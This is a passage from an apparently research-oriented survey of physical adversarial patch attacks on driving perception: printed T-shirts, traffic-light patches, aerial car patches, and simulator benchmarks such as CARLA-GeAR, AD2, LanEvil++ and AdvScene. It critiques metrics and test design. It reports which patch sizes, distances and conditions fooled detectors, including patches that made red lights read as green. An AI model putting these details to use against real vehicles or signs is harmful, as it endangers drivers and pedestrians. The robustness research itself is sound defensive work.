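For *AdvT-shirt-1K*, researchers at Fudan University printed nine patch designs on T-shirts to hide the wearer from a person detector. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) report 1,131 photographs of 20 participants in places such as a campus, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. Some photographs show one person and others more than ten. The boxes mark both people and patches, so the set, unlike APRICOT, can be used to count the people a detector misses. The researchers say the images and code are publicly available.

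In digital tests on a standard set of pedestrian photographs, their patch for the detector YOLOv5s had an attack success rate of 69.9%, compared with 15.5% for a square of random noise. For the real T-shirts, they give only a graph of YOLOv5s's performance at different confidence thresholds, which they interpret as evidence that the shirts work. The two tests used different people and scenes, so comparing them doesn't show how much less effective the patch becomes when printed. They also revised their method several times during the six months of collection and labelling, so differences between shirts may be partly due to changes in the attack.

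Traffic lights are closer to the driving problem. For *Fool the Stoplight*, researchers in Karlsruhe labelled 388 outdoor photographs of a mobile traffic light of the kind found at construction sites, half showing red and half green. They used these photographs to choose a detector and compute the patches, so they are not a test set of attacks. They then put printed patches under the light, took more pictures from 2 to 10 metres away and judged by eye whether the attack had worked, but they give no success rate. They released their code but do not mention releasing the attack photographs.

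Even without a rate, the tests show how printing can change the kind of error an attack causes. When the researchers inserted one version of the patch digitally, the detector classified red lights as green. When they printed it, the detector missed the red light but did not report a green one. A patch 45 centimetres wide failed as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 centimetres performed about equally well at all distances.

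The results were also uneven when the group's research car drove towards a real traffic light. Under a bright, clear sky, the patch only slightly lowered the system's confidence in the red light. Under cloud, it sometimes made the system read the light as green. When several lights governed the same lane, a patch under one of them did not affect the car's decision. Within 2 metres, the system always recognised the red light again, but sometimes too late for the car to stop before the line. A set of photographs taken on one cloudy afternoon would have missed much of this variation.

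### Cars seen from above

The largest of these collections shows cars from the air. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports 5,225 frames filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and 2,126 frames filmed by a drone 60 metres above a car park. At 25 frames a second, the two sets total about five minutes of video, with three cars.

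Woo and Lee's frames may come from an earlier study. Their table of physical results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which used scenes with the same names, the same camera heights and patches of the same dimensions. Du's group says its code and data are public, while Woo and Lee mention no release.

Both studies tested patches on the roof of a car and strips on the ground around it. They measured the effect on the *objectness score*, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. For the printed patches, the result is a ratio:

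$$\text{OSR}=\frac{\text{mean objectness score in frames with the patch}}{\text{mean objectness score in frames without it}}.$$

A ratio of 0.2 means the patch removed 80% of the detector's confidence. The detector may still report the car if the remaining score is above its threshold, so the ratio does not measure how often the detector misses cars.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the strips on the ground lowered the objectness score by an average of 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. But the roof patch was stronger in print. On the side street it lowered the score by 66% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving, while the strips lowered it by 57% for one car and 25% for another. The digital and printed figures use slightly different averages, but that doesn't explain so large a reversal. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the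 car, whereas small errors in placing the strips change their position relative to it.

The roof patch lost almost none of its effect when printed and used on the side street, unlike the patches in APRICOT. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues computed their patches on hundreds of images of the street or car park where they would use them, while APRICOT's patches had to work anywhere. Even so, the roof patch's effect in the car park ranged from 25% to 79%.

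Part of the effect comes from covering the car. In the digital tests, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2% without a patch, 20.0% with a random pattern on the roof and 6.0% with the computed patch. The random pattern thus caused more than 70% of the decline, although Woo and Lee attribute it mainly to the computed pattern. Their explanation fits the objectness scores better, because the random pattern lowered those scores by only 29%. Their printed results include no random pattern for comparison.

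*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested digital and printed patches against Faster R-CNN and concluded that they were not a major security threat in the scenario it examined, though it does not claim that every such attack would fail.

### Attacks filmed from a moving car

No research paper seems to have released a labelled set of printed attacks filmed from a moving car on the road. Individual recordings have circulated, such as the videos from the 2017 sticker experiments, but they show only a few signs. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), in a review of defences, still describes the lack of patch datasets as a significant limit on progress.

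Several groups have made suitable recordings for their own papers. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone inside a car to film the approach to a person holding a printed patch, at about 7 kilometres an hour. They repeated the drive without the patch on the same road at about the same time of day, and measured the longest time the detector continuously missed the person. This is a better measure of danger than the share of frames in which the detector missed the person, because ten misses in a row give a car less chance to react than ten scattered ones. But a car travels about 2 metres in one second at that speed and 14 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, so the times do not apply to city traffic.

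Tests with a stationary camera can vary the conditions more systematically, though the number of combinations grows quickly. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, researchers photographed 30 printed patches at five light levels, three distances up to 9 metres and a range of angles. They took 540 frames, or 18 per patch on average, which is barely enough for one angle at each combination of light and distance. The photographs still revealed a problem that digital tests had missed. The PAD defence, which had done well on digital patches, tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also varied distance and angle in its tests of printed patches along the edges of traffic signs, but the targets were classifiers, not detectors.

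The closest match with a public download was recorded indoors with small robot cars. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) links to camera and lidar recordings of several signs, sorted by distance. The researchers describe the recordings as data for computing patches.

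## CARLA-GeAR: attacks staged in a driving simulator

A driving simulator can render a street with and without a patch from exactly the same viewpoint, changing nothing else. When a real street is photographed with and without a printed patch, the sun, traffic and camera all move slightly between shots.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, give another reason to use a simulator. The adversarial pattern is part of the scene, so it goes through the same lighting, perspective and image processing as everything around it. Liu's group built a tool for making datasets of such scenes in CARLA, which Buttazzo's group in Pisa had used for its billboard patches.

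The Pisa group turned its own experiments into a dataset generator called CARLA-GeAR, which Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024) describe in *CARLA-GEAR*.

### How the generator works

CARLA-GeAR places patches on billboards beside the road or on the back of a truck ahead of the car. The group's datasets cover ten situations. Nine use billboards, including three with two billboards, and one uses a truck. For each image, the software clears the street, puts the car at a random distance from the patch, adds random vehicles and pedestrians, and saves the camera image.

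The simulator tracks the position of every object, so CARLA-GeAR can generate labels automatically. It does this for four tasks: segmentation, 2D object detection, 3D object detection from paired cameras, and depth estimation from a single camera. The files use the Cityscapes, KITTI and COCO formats, so researchers can run the usual scoring code on them.

The attacks are white-box. To attack a network, the researchers collect 100 images of a billboard without a patch and compute the patch from them, using the method from their 2022 billboard tests. They then load the patch into CARLA as the billboard's surface and collect new images for the test. Loading the patch is a kind of virtual printing, because CARLA draws it with its own light and shading.

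In the billboard layout the group adopted, each patch measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres, more than 400 times the area of REAP's small patch. An attacker would need control of a billboard to display a patch this large.

Each situation has three matching sets of 50 test images. One shows the patch computed for the network, one a random patch, and one no patch. All three use the same random seed, so the cars, pedestrians and camera positions are identical. If $S$ is the network's score on each set, its total loss splits into two parts:

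$$S_{\text{none}}-S_{\text{patch}}=\big(S_{\text{none}}-S_{\text{random}}\big)+\big(S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{patch}}\big).$$

The first part is the effect of putting any bright pattern on the billboard, and the second is the effect of the computed pattern.

However, 50 images of one billboard all show the same patch on the same street, so they are not independent tests. One unusually weak patch could affect all of them. The number of situations, ten, is a better guide to how much evidence there is than the number of images.

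### What the defence tests found

Nesti's group attacked seven networks and compared four defences. Local Gradient Smoothing filters out areas of fine, high-contrast detail, which are typical of adversarial patches. Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron detect unusually strong activity inside the network. The group tested how well these three detect patches, and how well Z-Mask and Local Gradient Smoothing remove the patches' effect.

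The researchers scored the alarms by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that an alarm rates a randomly chosen patched image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect alarm would score 1. The alarms did well for most networks and situations, and Z-Mask was the most consistent. But all three did poorly at two of the billboards and on the truck, which surprised the researchers.

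The clean images in this comparison had no patch, so an alarm that reacts to any garish billboard would also have scored well. Comparing computed patches with random ones would be a stricter test, and the datasets already contain the necessary images.

Defences that remove patches sometimes did more harm than good. In six of the ten situations, the patches had little effect on DDRNet, a segmentation network, and the defences lowered its score. This matters because almost every billboard a car passes is harmless.

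For 2D object detection, mean average precision (mAP) barely fell under attack, although the researchers say the patches did disrupt detections. They attribute the mismatch partly to CARLA's labels, which can include objects that are hidden or too finely detailed. A detector misses such objects with or without a patch, which reduces the patch's effect on the score. The researchers conclude that a proper benchmark needs new metrics and call CARLA-GeAR only a first step towards one.

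Counting each kind of error separately would help. Armory, a software toolkit for testing defences, does this for another patch attack in CARLA. In one set of results in Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, the attack lowered mAP from 0.76 to 0.68. The share of objects that disappeared rose from 19% to 27%, and false detections rose from 3.97 to 4.48 per image, while the misclassification rate stayed at 6%. The patch therefore mainly hid objects and created false ones, which readers could not tell from the drop in mAP alone. Even without an attack, the detector made about four false detections per image, which suggests that it had trouble with the simulated streets or their labels.

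CARLA-GeAR's attacks did not include adaptive ones, meaning patches designed to get past the defences. Nesti and colleagues left these out because their paper was about the tool. Without them, the defences may look stronger than they are.

Researchers can download the finished datasets from the project page, *Generation of datasets for Adversarial Robustness evaluation*. Like APRICOT's prints, the patches in them target particular networks and will become outdated, but researchers can use the generator to make new ones. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tests a defence in one of CARLA-GeAR's scenes with two billboards, but adds different objects at random, so its results aren't directly comparable to those of Nesti's group.

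### Testing every angle, distance and hour

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) put adversarial patterns on the vehicles, people and traffic signs that a detector has to find. Their benchmark tests 23 published attacks on 48 detectors, in more than 8,000 evaluations. They mention an earlier CARLA dataset, DCI, whose experiments covered three detectors and three attacks.

PADetBench also has three matching versions of its scenes, with clean objects, with random noise on the objects, and with the adversarial pattern on them. The camera can view an object from different distances, heights and sides, and the sun follows a realistic path over 24 hours. Researchers can therefore change the distance while keeping the angle, weather and light the same.

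The benchmark defines the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $M$ is the detector's score, such as mAP or mean average recall. For physical attacks, Lian's group recommends recall, which false alarms don't affect.

Suppose recall is 80% on clean cars, 70% on cars with random noise and 60% on cars with the adversarial pattern. The formula gives a success rate of 1 − 60/80, or 25%, but random noise alone accounts for half of the drop in recall. Using the noisy cars as the baseline would give 1 − 60/70, or 14%. Neither figure is comparable to REAP's success rate, which counts individual signs.

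PADetBench covers far more detectors than CARLA-GeAR, but its attacks are probably weaker. It reuses patterns that earlier researchers computed, usually for a few particular models, so most of its tests are transfer attacks. It also includes only three attacks on signs, one of which is RP2.

Researchers can use simulated weather to test whether a pattern works only in the conditions used to design it. *RAUCA* (2024) presents a method for computing camouflage that covers a whole vehicle. The researchers designed the camouflage under 16 weather conditions, then tested it under those and 16 new ones, including a rainy night and a dust storm.

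CARLA-GeAR's weather test was much narrower, comparing five conditions at noon and sunset. It left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on them. The attack's strength hardly varied, so the researchers used clear weather at noon for everything else. The results don't show whether a billboard patch would work at night under street lighting.

### Attacks on a car that keeps driving

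All these tests score images separately. CARLA-GeAR moves the car to a new position for every image, so a wrong prediction has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, ran closed-loop tests in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser. Both are *end-to-end* driving systems, which learn to plan the car's path directly from sensor data. They use lidar as well as cameras, but the researchers attacked only the camera images, in three ways:

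- Poltergeist uses sound waves to disturb a camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture.
- ESIA uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips to the picture.
- SNAL makes faint digital changes that cause a detector to report objects that aren't there.

The researchers imitated the first two by editing the simulated images, so they did not test whether someone could aim sound or radio waves at a moving car. The attacker had no access to the driving systems and could not query them.

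The driving score combines progress with safety:

$$\text{DS}=R\times\prod_j p_j,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed and each $p_j$ is a penalty for one offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting another vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

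Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives their scores when the attack affected every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame, at 20 frames a second. For SNAL, the number is the largest allowed change to a pixel value.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
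| Poltergeist | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| SNAL, 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| SNAL, 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| ESIA, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| ESIA, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| ESIA, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Continuous blur was clearly disastrous. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights, while Interfuser got stuck after 9% of the route.

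The other results are hard to interpret. With ESIA on every fourth frame, Transfuser scored 13 at the lowest attack strength and 100 at the highest. In three of the 18 settings, Interfuser scored higher under attack than in its unattacked run. In the unattacked run, it drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time before finishing the route. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of the 18 settings.

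Chance probably explains much of this. All the drives used the same 1,130-metre route, and the scores appear to come from one drive per setting, because they match exact products of the penalties. If so, a single collision accounts for the difference between 60 and 100. Sahu's group suggests that ESIA's effect depends on whether the coloured strips happen to cover something important, and also notes some randomness in the simulator.

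Closed-loop testing makes this problem worse. Once an attack changes the steering slightly, the car's cameras capture different images and the surrounding traffic reacts differently. The same random seed no longer produces matching scenes, so researchers need many drives with and without the attack to measure its effect.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector to recognise attacked frames. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a new route, but those samples contained the same three attacks as its training data. The researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

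Some simulator tests are also called "adversarial" but leave the sensors alone and make other road users behave badly, such as a car cutting in suddenly. These mainly test planning, since a car that sees everything correctly could still crash. Other tools vary the weather or cover part of the camera. Sahu's group puts ANTI-CARLA, a testing framework from 2022, in this category and distinguishes it from work on adversarial attacks. Poltergeist is harder to classify because its simulated effect is ordinary blur. That would count as a corruption in RoboBEV, but in Poltergeist an attacker decides when it happens.

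### Shadows and reflections without an attacker

Researchers can also use the same simulator to test vision models on misleading scenes that no attacker created. For example, a lane detector can misclassify the shadow of a railing as a painted line. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, present LanEvil++, a CARLA benchmark of 14 such illusions in four groups: shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic that hides the lane markings. They used American and British crash records to help choose the illusions.

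LanEvil++ has 94 scenes and 90,292 images: 40,000 clean training images, 14,251 clean test images and 36,041 test images with illusions at five levels of severity. Zhang's group trained seven lane detectors on the simulated training images, so the training and test images shared CARLA's graphics. On average, the illusions lowered accuracy by 5.27 percentage points and F1 by 10.49 points.

The two scores differ because accuracy counts points along a lane, while F1 counts whole lanes. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true one, and a lane counts as found only if more than 85% of its predicted points are correct. If a shadow bends the last fifth of a predicted line away from the real lane, the other 80% of the points still count toward accuracy, but the whole lane counts as missed in F1.

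The most harmful illusion also depends on the score used. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.2 points, but reflections lowered F1 the most, by an average of 13.4 points against 12.8 for shadows. The detector GANet had the largest absolute drop in F1, from 83.3% to 68.6%. UFLD dropped fewer points, from 31.7% to 23.6%, but lost a larger share of its original score.

Severity mattered more than any of these differences. The F1 loss was 6.94 points at the mildest level and 33.89 at the strongest. If the loss grows with severity, as Zhang and colleagues report, an equally weighted average of the five levels would be at least 12.3 points. The reported average is only 10.49, so mild illusions probably make up most of the test. A CARLA test that averaged over adversarial patches of different sizes would have the same problem, because its result would depend on the mix of sizes.

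Zhang's group also ran closed-loop tests on eight of the scenes, repeating each one five times. One of the systems tested was LMDrive, which uses a language model to drive. The researchers counted a failure when it moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, though such a small movement doesn't always cause a crash. The failure rate was 77.5% with illusions, compared with a baseline of 11.25% without them. For OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system used in real cars, the group reports the same kind of deviation in 92.31% of frames with road damage, but gives no rate for undamaged roads.

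### Rendered images and camera images

The main objection to all of these tests is that CARLA's images differ from real camera images in ways that affect a neural network's output. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this threatens the validity of their results. They adjusted three of their networks to CARLA's images before testing them, so those three were no longer exactly the same as the versions other researchers had trained on real photographs.

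LanEvil++ measures the gap directly. Zhang's group trained one type of lane detector, LaneATT, on three real lane datasets and on the simulated images, then tested the detectors trained on real images on simulated ones, and vice versa. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Real dataset | Trained on real images, tested on real images | Trained on real images, tested on LanEvil++ | Trained on LanEvil++, tested on real images |
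|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8% | 48.3% | 91.6% |
| CULane | 76.7% | 56.0% | 69.3% |
| LLAMAS | 93.7% | 58.3% | 89.2% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as small. That is reasonable for detectors trained in the simulator, which scored only about 5 to 7 points lower on real roads than detectors trained there. But a robustness test usually does the reverse, testing a network trained on real roads in a simulator. Detectors tested this way scored 21 to 48 points lower than on real images. The illusions in the LanEvil++ test images account for some of this drop, but they lowered the scores of the seven lane detectors by only about 10 points on average. Different kinds of road and different labelling rules may also contribute.

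The researchers also asked 100 people to rate how natural the images looked on a five-point scale. Simulated images scored 3.89 and real ones 3.98. People evidently found the simulated images convincing, but the F1 scores show that a network can perform poorly on them.

Comparing clean and patched versions of the same simulated scene partly controls for the simulator's artificial look, because both versions share it, but the patch might still have a different effect on a real road. A network that detects a simulated pedestrian with low confidence may need only a small disturbance to miss it. CARLA may also draw a patch in colours that a printer can't reproduce, which would make the attack look too strong.

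The best way to check a simulated result is to repeat the test physically. The Pisa group's 2022 billboard experiment did this for a few patches, and tests in CARLA predicted the results on a real street better than tests on Cityscapes images had.

Zhang's group rebuilt four of its simulated routes on a tabletop track, using lamps to cast shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. On matching images, LaneATT's accuracy was 71.1% in the simulator and 69.6% on the track. The four routes also ranked in the same order of difficulty in both settings, although they differed by only a few points.

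Two small robots then each drove every route ten times without illusions and ten times with them. The first, which used LaneATT, finished 32 of 40 drives without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. The second used a vision-language model, and its finished drives fell from 23 to 4. These are large effects, but the researchers did not run the same robots in the simulator, so the experiment can't show whether CARLA would have correctly predicted how often they failed. The first robot also moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and neither test involved an attacker.

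For *RAUCA*, researchers printed their camouflage and four earlier designs, stuck them on 1:12 scale model cars, and photographed the cars at different times of day. This tests how well the patterns work when printed and seen in daylight. But a model car is only about 40 centimetres long, so it can't reproduce the curved panels, reflections and viewing distances of a full-size car on the road. AdvScene addresses the gap between simulation and reality differently, by building its virtual streets from real Waymo recordings.

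## AdvScene: patches tested in reconstructed Waymo scenes

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests adversarial patches in three-dimensional models of real places. Its software builds each model from pictures taken at several positions, attaches one patch to a surface, and renders the scene from positions where no picture was taken. The method combines the free choice of viewpoint in a simulator like CARLA, whose streets are invented, with the real streets in REAP, which tests each photograph separately. Yuan and Zhang tried it on 28 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset.

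### How AdvScene builds a patched scene

AdvScene uses *3D Gaussian splatting*, a technique from *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). It represents a scene as a cloud of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs, called Gaussians. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. To draw a view, software projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that overlap at each pixel, from front to back:

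$$C=\sum_i c_i\,a_i\prod_{j<i}(1-a_j).$$

Here $C$ is the colour of the pixel, $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob from the front, and $a_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a white blob with an opacity of 0.6 in front of a solid black one produces a light grey of 0.6. The software compares its renderings with the recorded pictures and adjusts the blobs until the two match closely. It can then draw new views quickly, at 30 or more high-definition images a second in the 2023 paper.

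AdvScene works in four stages:

1. It reconstructs the scene from pictures without a patch.
2. An existing attack method computes a patch for the target object in one of those pictures, called the anchor view. By default the patch covers 20% of the object, and the computation uses expectation over transformation.
3. AdvScene embeds the patch in the three-dimensional model.
4. It renders the patched scene from many positions and runs the vision model on every image.

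The third stage is the hardest, because the attacked picture shows the patch from only one side. Many arrangements of blobs would look right from there and wrong from elsewhere, such as a patch floating in front of the sign. AdvScene recolours the blobs that already form the sign's surface, without moving them, and adds many small new ones to reproduce the fine pattern. Two losses control how the anchor view looks:

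$$L_{\text{patch}}=\frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\|I(p)-I^{\star}(p)\|_1}{\sum_p M(p)},\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\sum_p (1-M(p))\,\|I(p)-I^{0}(p)\|_1}{\sum_p (1-M(p))}.$$

Here $I$ is the current rendering, $I^{\star}$ is the attacked picture, $I^0$ is the clean rendering, and $M(p)$ is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The first loss pulls the patch area towards the attacked picture, and the second keeps the rest of the image close to the clean rendering. Further terms penalise stray changes in other views, and a limit on movement keeps the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the sign's front.

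The new blobs add detail to the patch but make the shape of the surface less accurate. When Yuan and Zhang left them out, the average error in the patch area rose from 0.127 to 0.333, but the error in depth from other views fell from 0.124 to 0.046.

### The operational envelope

The result of an AdvScene test is the patch's *operational envelope*, the set of viewing conditions under which it succeeds. Let $\theta$ be one viewing condition, which combines the direction of the camera, its position relative to the object, and lens settings such as zoom. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all conditions under consideration, and let $S(\theta)$ be 1 if the attack succeeds under condition $\theta$ and 0 if it fails. The envelope is

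$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}.$$

Testing a patch at several distances and angles is more informative than a single success. Suppose an attacker computes a patch for a stop sign seen from 20 metres away and 15 degrees to the side, and a researcher then tests it at 16 combinations of distance and angle.

| Distance | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
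| 20 m | Success | Success (anchor) | Failure | Failure |
| 30 m | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| 40 m | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The patch fails in 12 of the 16 cells, but a test at the anchor view alone would give it a success rate of 100%, the same as a patch that worked in all 16.

A passing car goes through only some of the cells, so the share of successful cells does not measure the risk to that car. On a straight road, if the car's lane runs 5 metres to the side of the sign, the viewing angle is about 7 degrees at 40 metres, 14 degrees at 20 metres and 27 degrees at 10 metres. In this example, the patch would work at around 20 metres and fail before and after that. Software that kept its detection of the sign from 30 or 40 metres might still stop the car.

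### Comparison with printed patches

To check the renderings, Yuan and Zhang reconstructed seven real scenes, with an average of about 305 images per scene. The target was a traffic sign in three scenes and a household or office item, such as a laptop or a book, in the other four. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and photographed it from many positions, then rendered the patched model from the same positions. Each patch was meant to make an image classifier output one particular wrong label.

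For comparison, they also pasted the patch as a flat picture onto renderings of the clean scene. They measured how well each method matched the photographs by

$$\text{consistency}=1-\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{printed}}\big|,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. Over all views, the printed patches succeeded 45.26% of the time, AdvScene's 45.96% and the pasted ones 51.72%. The consistency is therefore 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasting, which makes the methods look similar. The results by distance and angle are further apart.

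| Distance | Angle | Printed | AdvScene | Pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
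| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

The printed patch almost never worked at close, steep angles, but the pasted one succeeded in about 60% of those views. Pasting also underestimated success from the front and from further away, so its errors largely cancelled out in the overall rate. The unweighted average consistency across the eight rows is 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for pasting. AdvScene is still clearly better, but the 99.30% figure also overstates its accuracy.

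Even within a row, the measure compares only success rates. If a printed patch fooled the classifier in 45 of 100 views and the rendered patch fooled it in a different 45, the consistency would still be 100%. Comparing the results view by view would be a stricter test.

The pasted patches did badly because they kept a frontal appearance when the camera saw the object from the side. REAP's patches narrow as a sign turns away, because REAP fits them to the sign's outline in each photograph, so this result may not apply to REAP. Yuan and Zhang's table of evaluation methods groups REAP with APRICOT as a "real-capture benchmark", although software draws REAP's patches onto real photographs, as their appendix acknowledges.

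### Results on the Waymo scenes

For the Waymo tests, the researchers chose scenes with traffic signs and computed patches to make a detector miss the sign. They used two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. In each scene they varied nine settings: three directions of camera rotation, the camera's position around and above the sign, its distance, the zoom, and two shifts of the image. Each setting had 91 values, with three slightly different versions of each value, for a total of 2,457 views per scene.

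Those numbers imply that only one setting changed at a time. The results therefore cover nine lines through the anchor view, not the whole envelope. A patch might still work at a longer distance or a steeper angle but fail when both change together, as they do when a real car approaches.

Detectors also miss clean signs in difficult views, so the main results use the *attack gain*:

$$\text{AG}=\text{ASR}_{\text{patched}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}},$$

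where the second term is the rate at which the detector misses the sign without a patch. The paper presents the Waymo results as graphs and descriptions, with no table of values.

The patches caused more missed signs under favourable conditions, but this effect weakened quickly as the distance, angle or position in the image changed. It weakened faster than in the 59 scenes the researchers used from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all sides. They attribute the difference to smaller targets, slanted views and busier backgrounds in the Waymo scenes.

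The effect also depended on which way the viewing angle changed. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the anchor view is already at an angle, and moving the camera shows more or less of the patch depending on the direction. Reporting only the size of the change would combine these two cases.

YOLOv8 and RT-DETR responded differently to the same changes in view, so two detectors that look equally vulnerable at the anchor view may be vulnerable over different parts of the approach. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 relies more on local texture and RT-DETR more on the surroundings, but they did not test this explanation.

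The attack gain can fall even as a detector misses more patched signs. Suppose a detector misses 10% of clean signs and 60% of patched ones at close range, but 70% and 90% farther away. The gain drops from 50 to 20 percentage points. The researchers also graph the raw success rates, which readers need to distinguish a weak patch from a weak detector.

These graphs give distance as a multiple of the distance at the anchor view. A value of 2 means 30 metres in a scene whose anchor is at 15 metres, and 80 metres in one whose anchor is at 40. The graphs therefore can't show the distance in metres at which a patch stops working.

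The accuracy of the Waymo results is also uncertain. In the comparison with printed patches, AdvScene overestimated attack success by 15 to 17 percentage points beyond 3 metres. The researchers therefore restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances, where the agreement was better. But a car's camera is rarely within 3 metres of a road sign, and a sign at 30 metres appears a tenth as wide in the image as one at 3 metres. The comparison also used a classifier rather than the detectors used in the Waymo tests.

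### What the recordings could and could not supply

Waymo's recordings suit reconstruction because they show each place repeatedly from known camera positions. Sun and colleagues supply the calibration of all five cameras, the car's position during each laser scan, and software that matches laser points to pixels, correcting for the car's movement during the exposure. At 50 kilometres an hour and ten frames a second, the car moves about 1.4 metres between frames, so one recording can show a sign from dozens of positions.

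The software can also use the laser points to place the first blobs, as *Real-time Photorealistic Dynamic Scene Representation and Rendering with 4D Gaussian Splatting* (2023) demonstrated on Waymo data. *Street Gaussians* (2024) reconstructed sequences from Waymo and KITTI, including their moving vehicles. Reconstruction could therefore extend other driving datasets in the same way, if they contain enough overlapping views.

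All the recorded views lie along the path the car took. At 30 metres from a sign, moving the camera 10 degrees around it means moving about 5 metres sideways, often into another lane or off the road. *WildCity* (2026), a testbed for city-scale reconstruction, compared views 1, 3 and 5 metres from the recorded path, and every method it tested got worse as that distance increased.

Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured this loss in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, using public recordings of the same streets from different lanes. They reconstructed a street from one lane and compared the renderings with real pictures from another. For standard Gaussian splatting, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image accuracy, fell from 21.4 decibels near the recorded views to 16.4 in the other lane, which corresponds to roughly three times the squared pixel error.

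Newer methods have reduced but not removed the problem. *EVolSplat4D* (2026) kept nearby lane markings clear after a 3-metre sideways shift on Waymo and PandaSet, another driving dataset. But the version that isn't fitted separately to each scene became less reliable in the background, where a distant sign would be.

Rendering errors affect detectors even when there is no patch. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, tested detectors on nuScenes pictures and on renderings of the same views, using a reconstruction method different from AdvScene's. On the renderings, the mean average precision of FCOS3D fell from 32.2% to 13.5%, and that of BEVFormer from 38.4% to 29.1%. A version of BEVFormer trained to tolerate rendering errors scored 32.3% on renderings of the original views and 26.9% when the viewpoint was shifted 2 metres sideways. Part of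 this last drop may come from the unusual viewpoint.

AdvScene calculates attack gain by subtracting the signs that a detector misses in clean renderings. But as in CARLA, a detector that is less sure of rendered objects may also be easier to fool, which would exaggerate the patch's effect.

Weather and light are harder to reconstruct than geometry. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare or spray at the time. AdvScene changes the viewpoint but not the weather, shadows or time of day. Nobody attached printed patches to the signs in the Waymo recordings, so there are no photographs to check the rendered patches against.

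### A fixed patch and a fixed drive

Yuan and Zhang deliberately evaluate existing patches instead of searching for stronger ones. They compute each patch from a single view and don't adjust it after placing it in the scene. The envelope therefore describes only that patch, and another patch on the same sign might work over a much wider area.

In the tests on CO3D, patches made without expectation over transformation worked almost nowhere except near the anchor view. Training patches on larger changes in position, scale and perspective considerably widened the range of views where they worked, up to a point. Training them only on blur and camera noise barely helped, and changing the penalties for unprintable colours or rough patterns made little difference.

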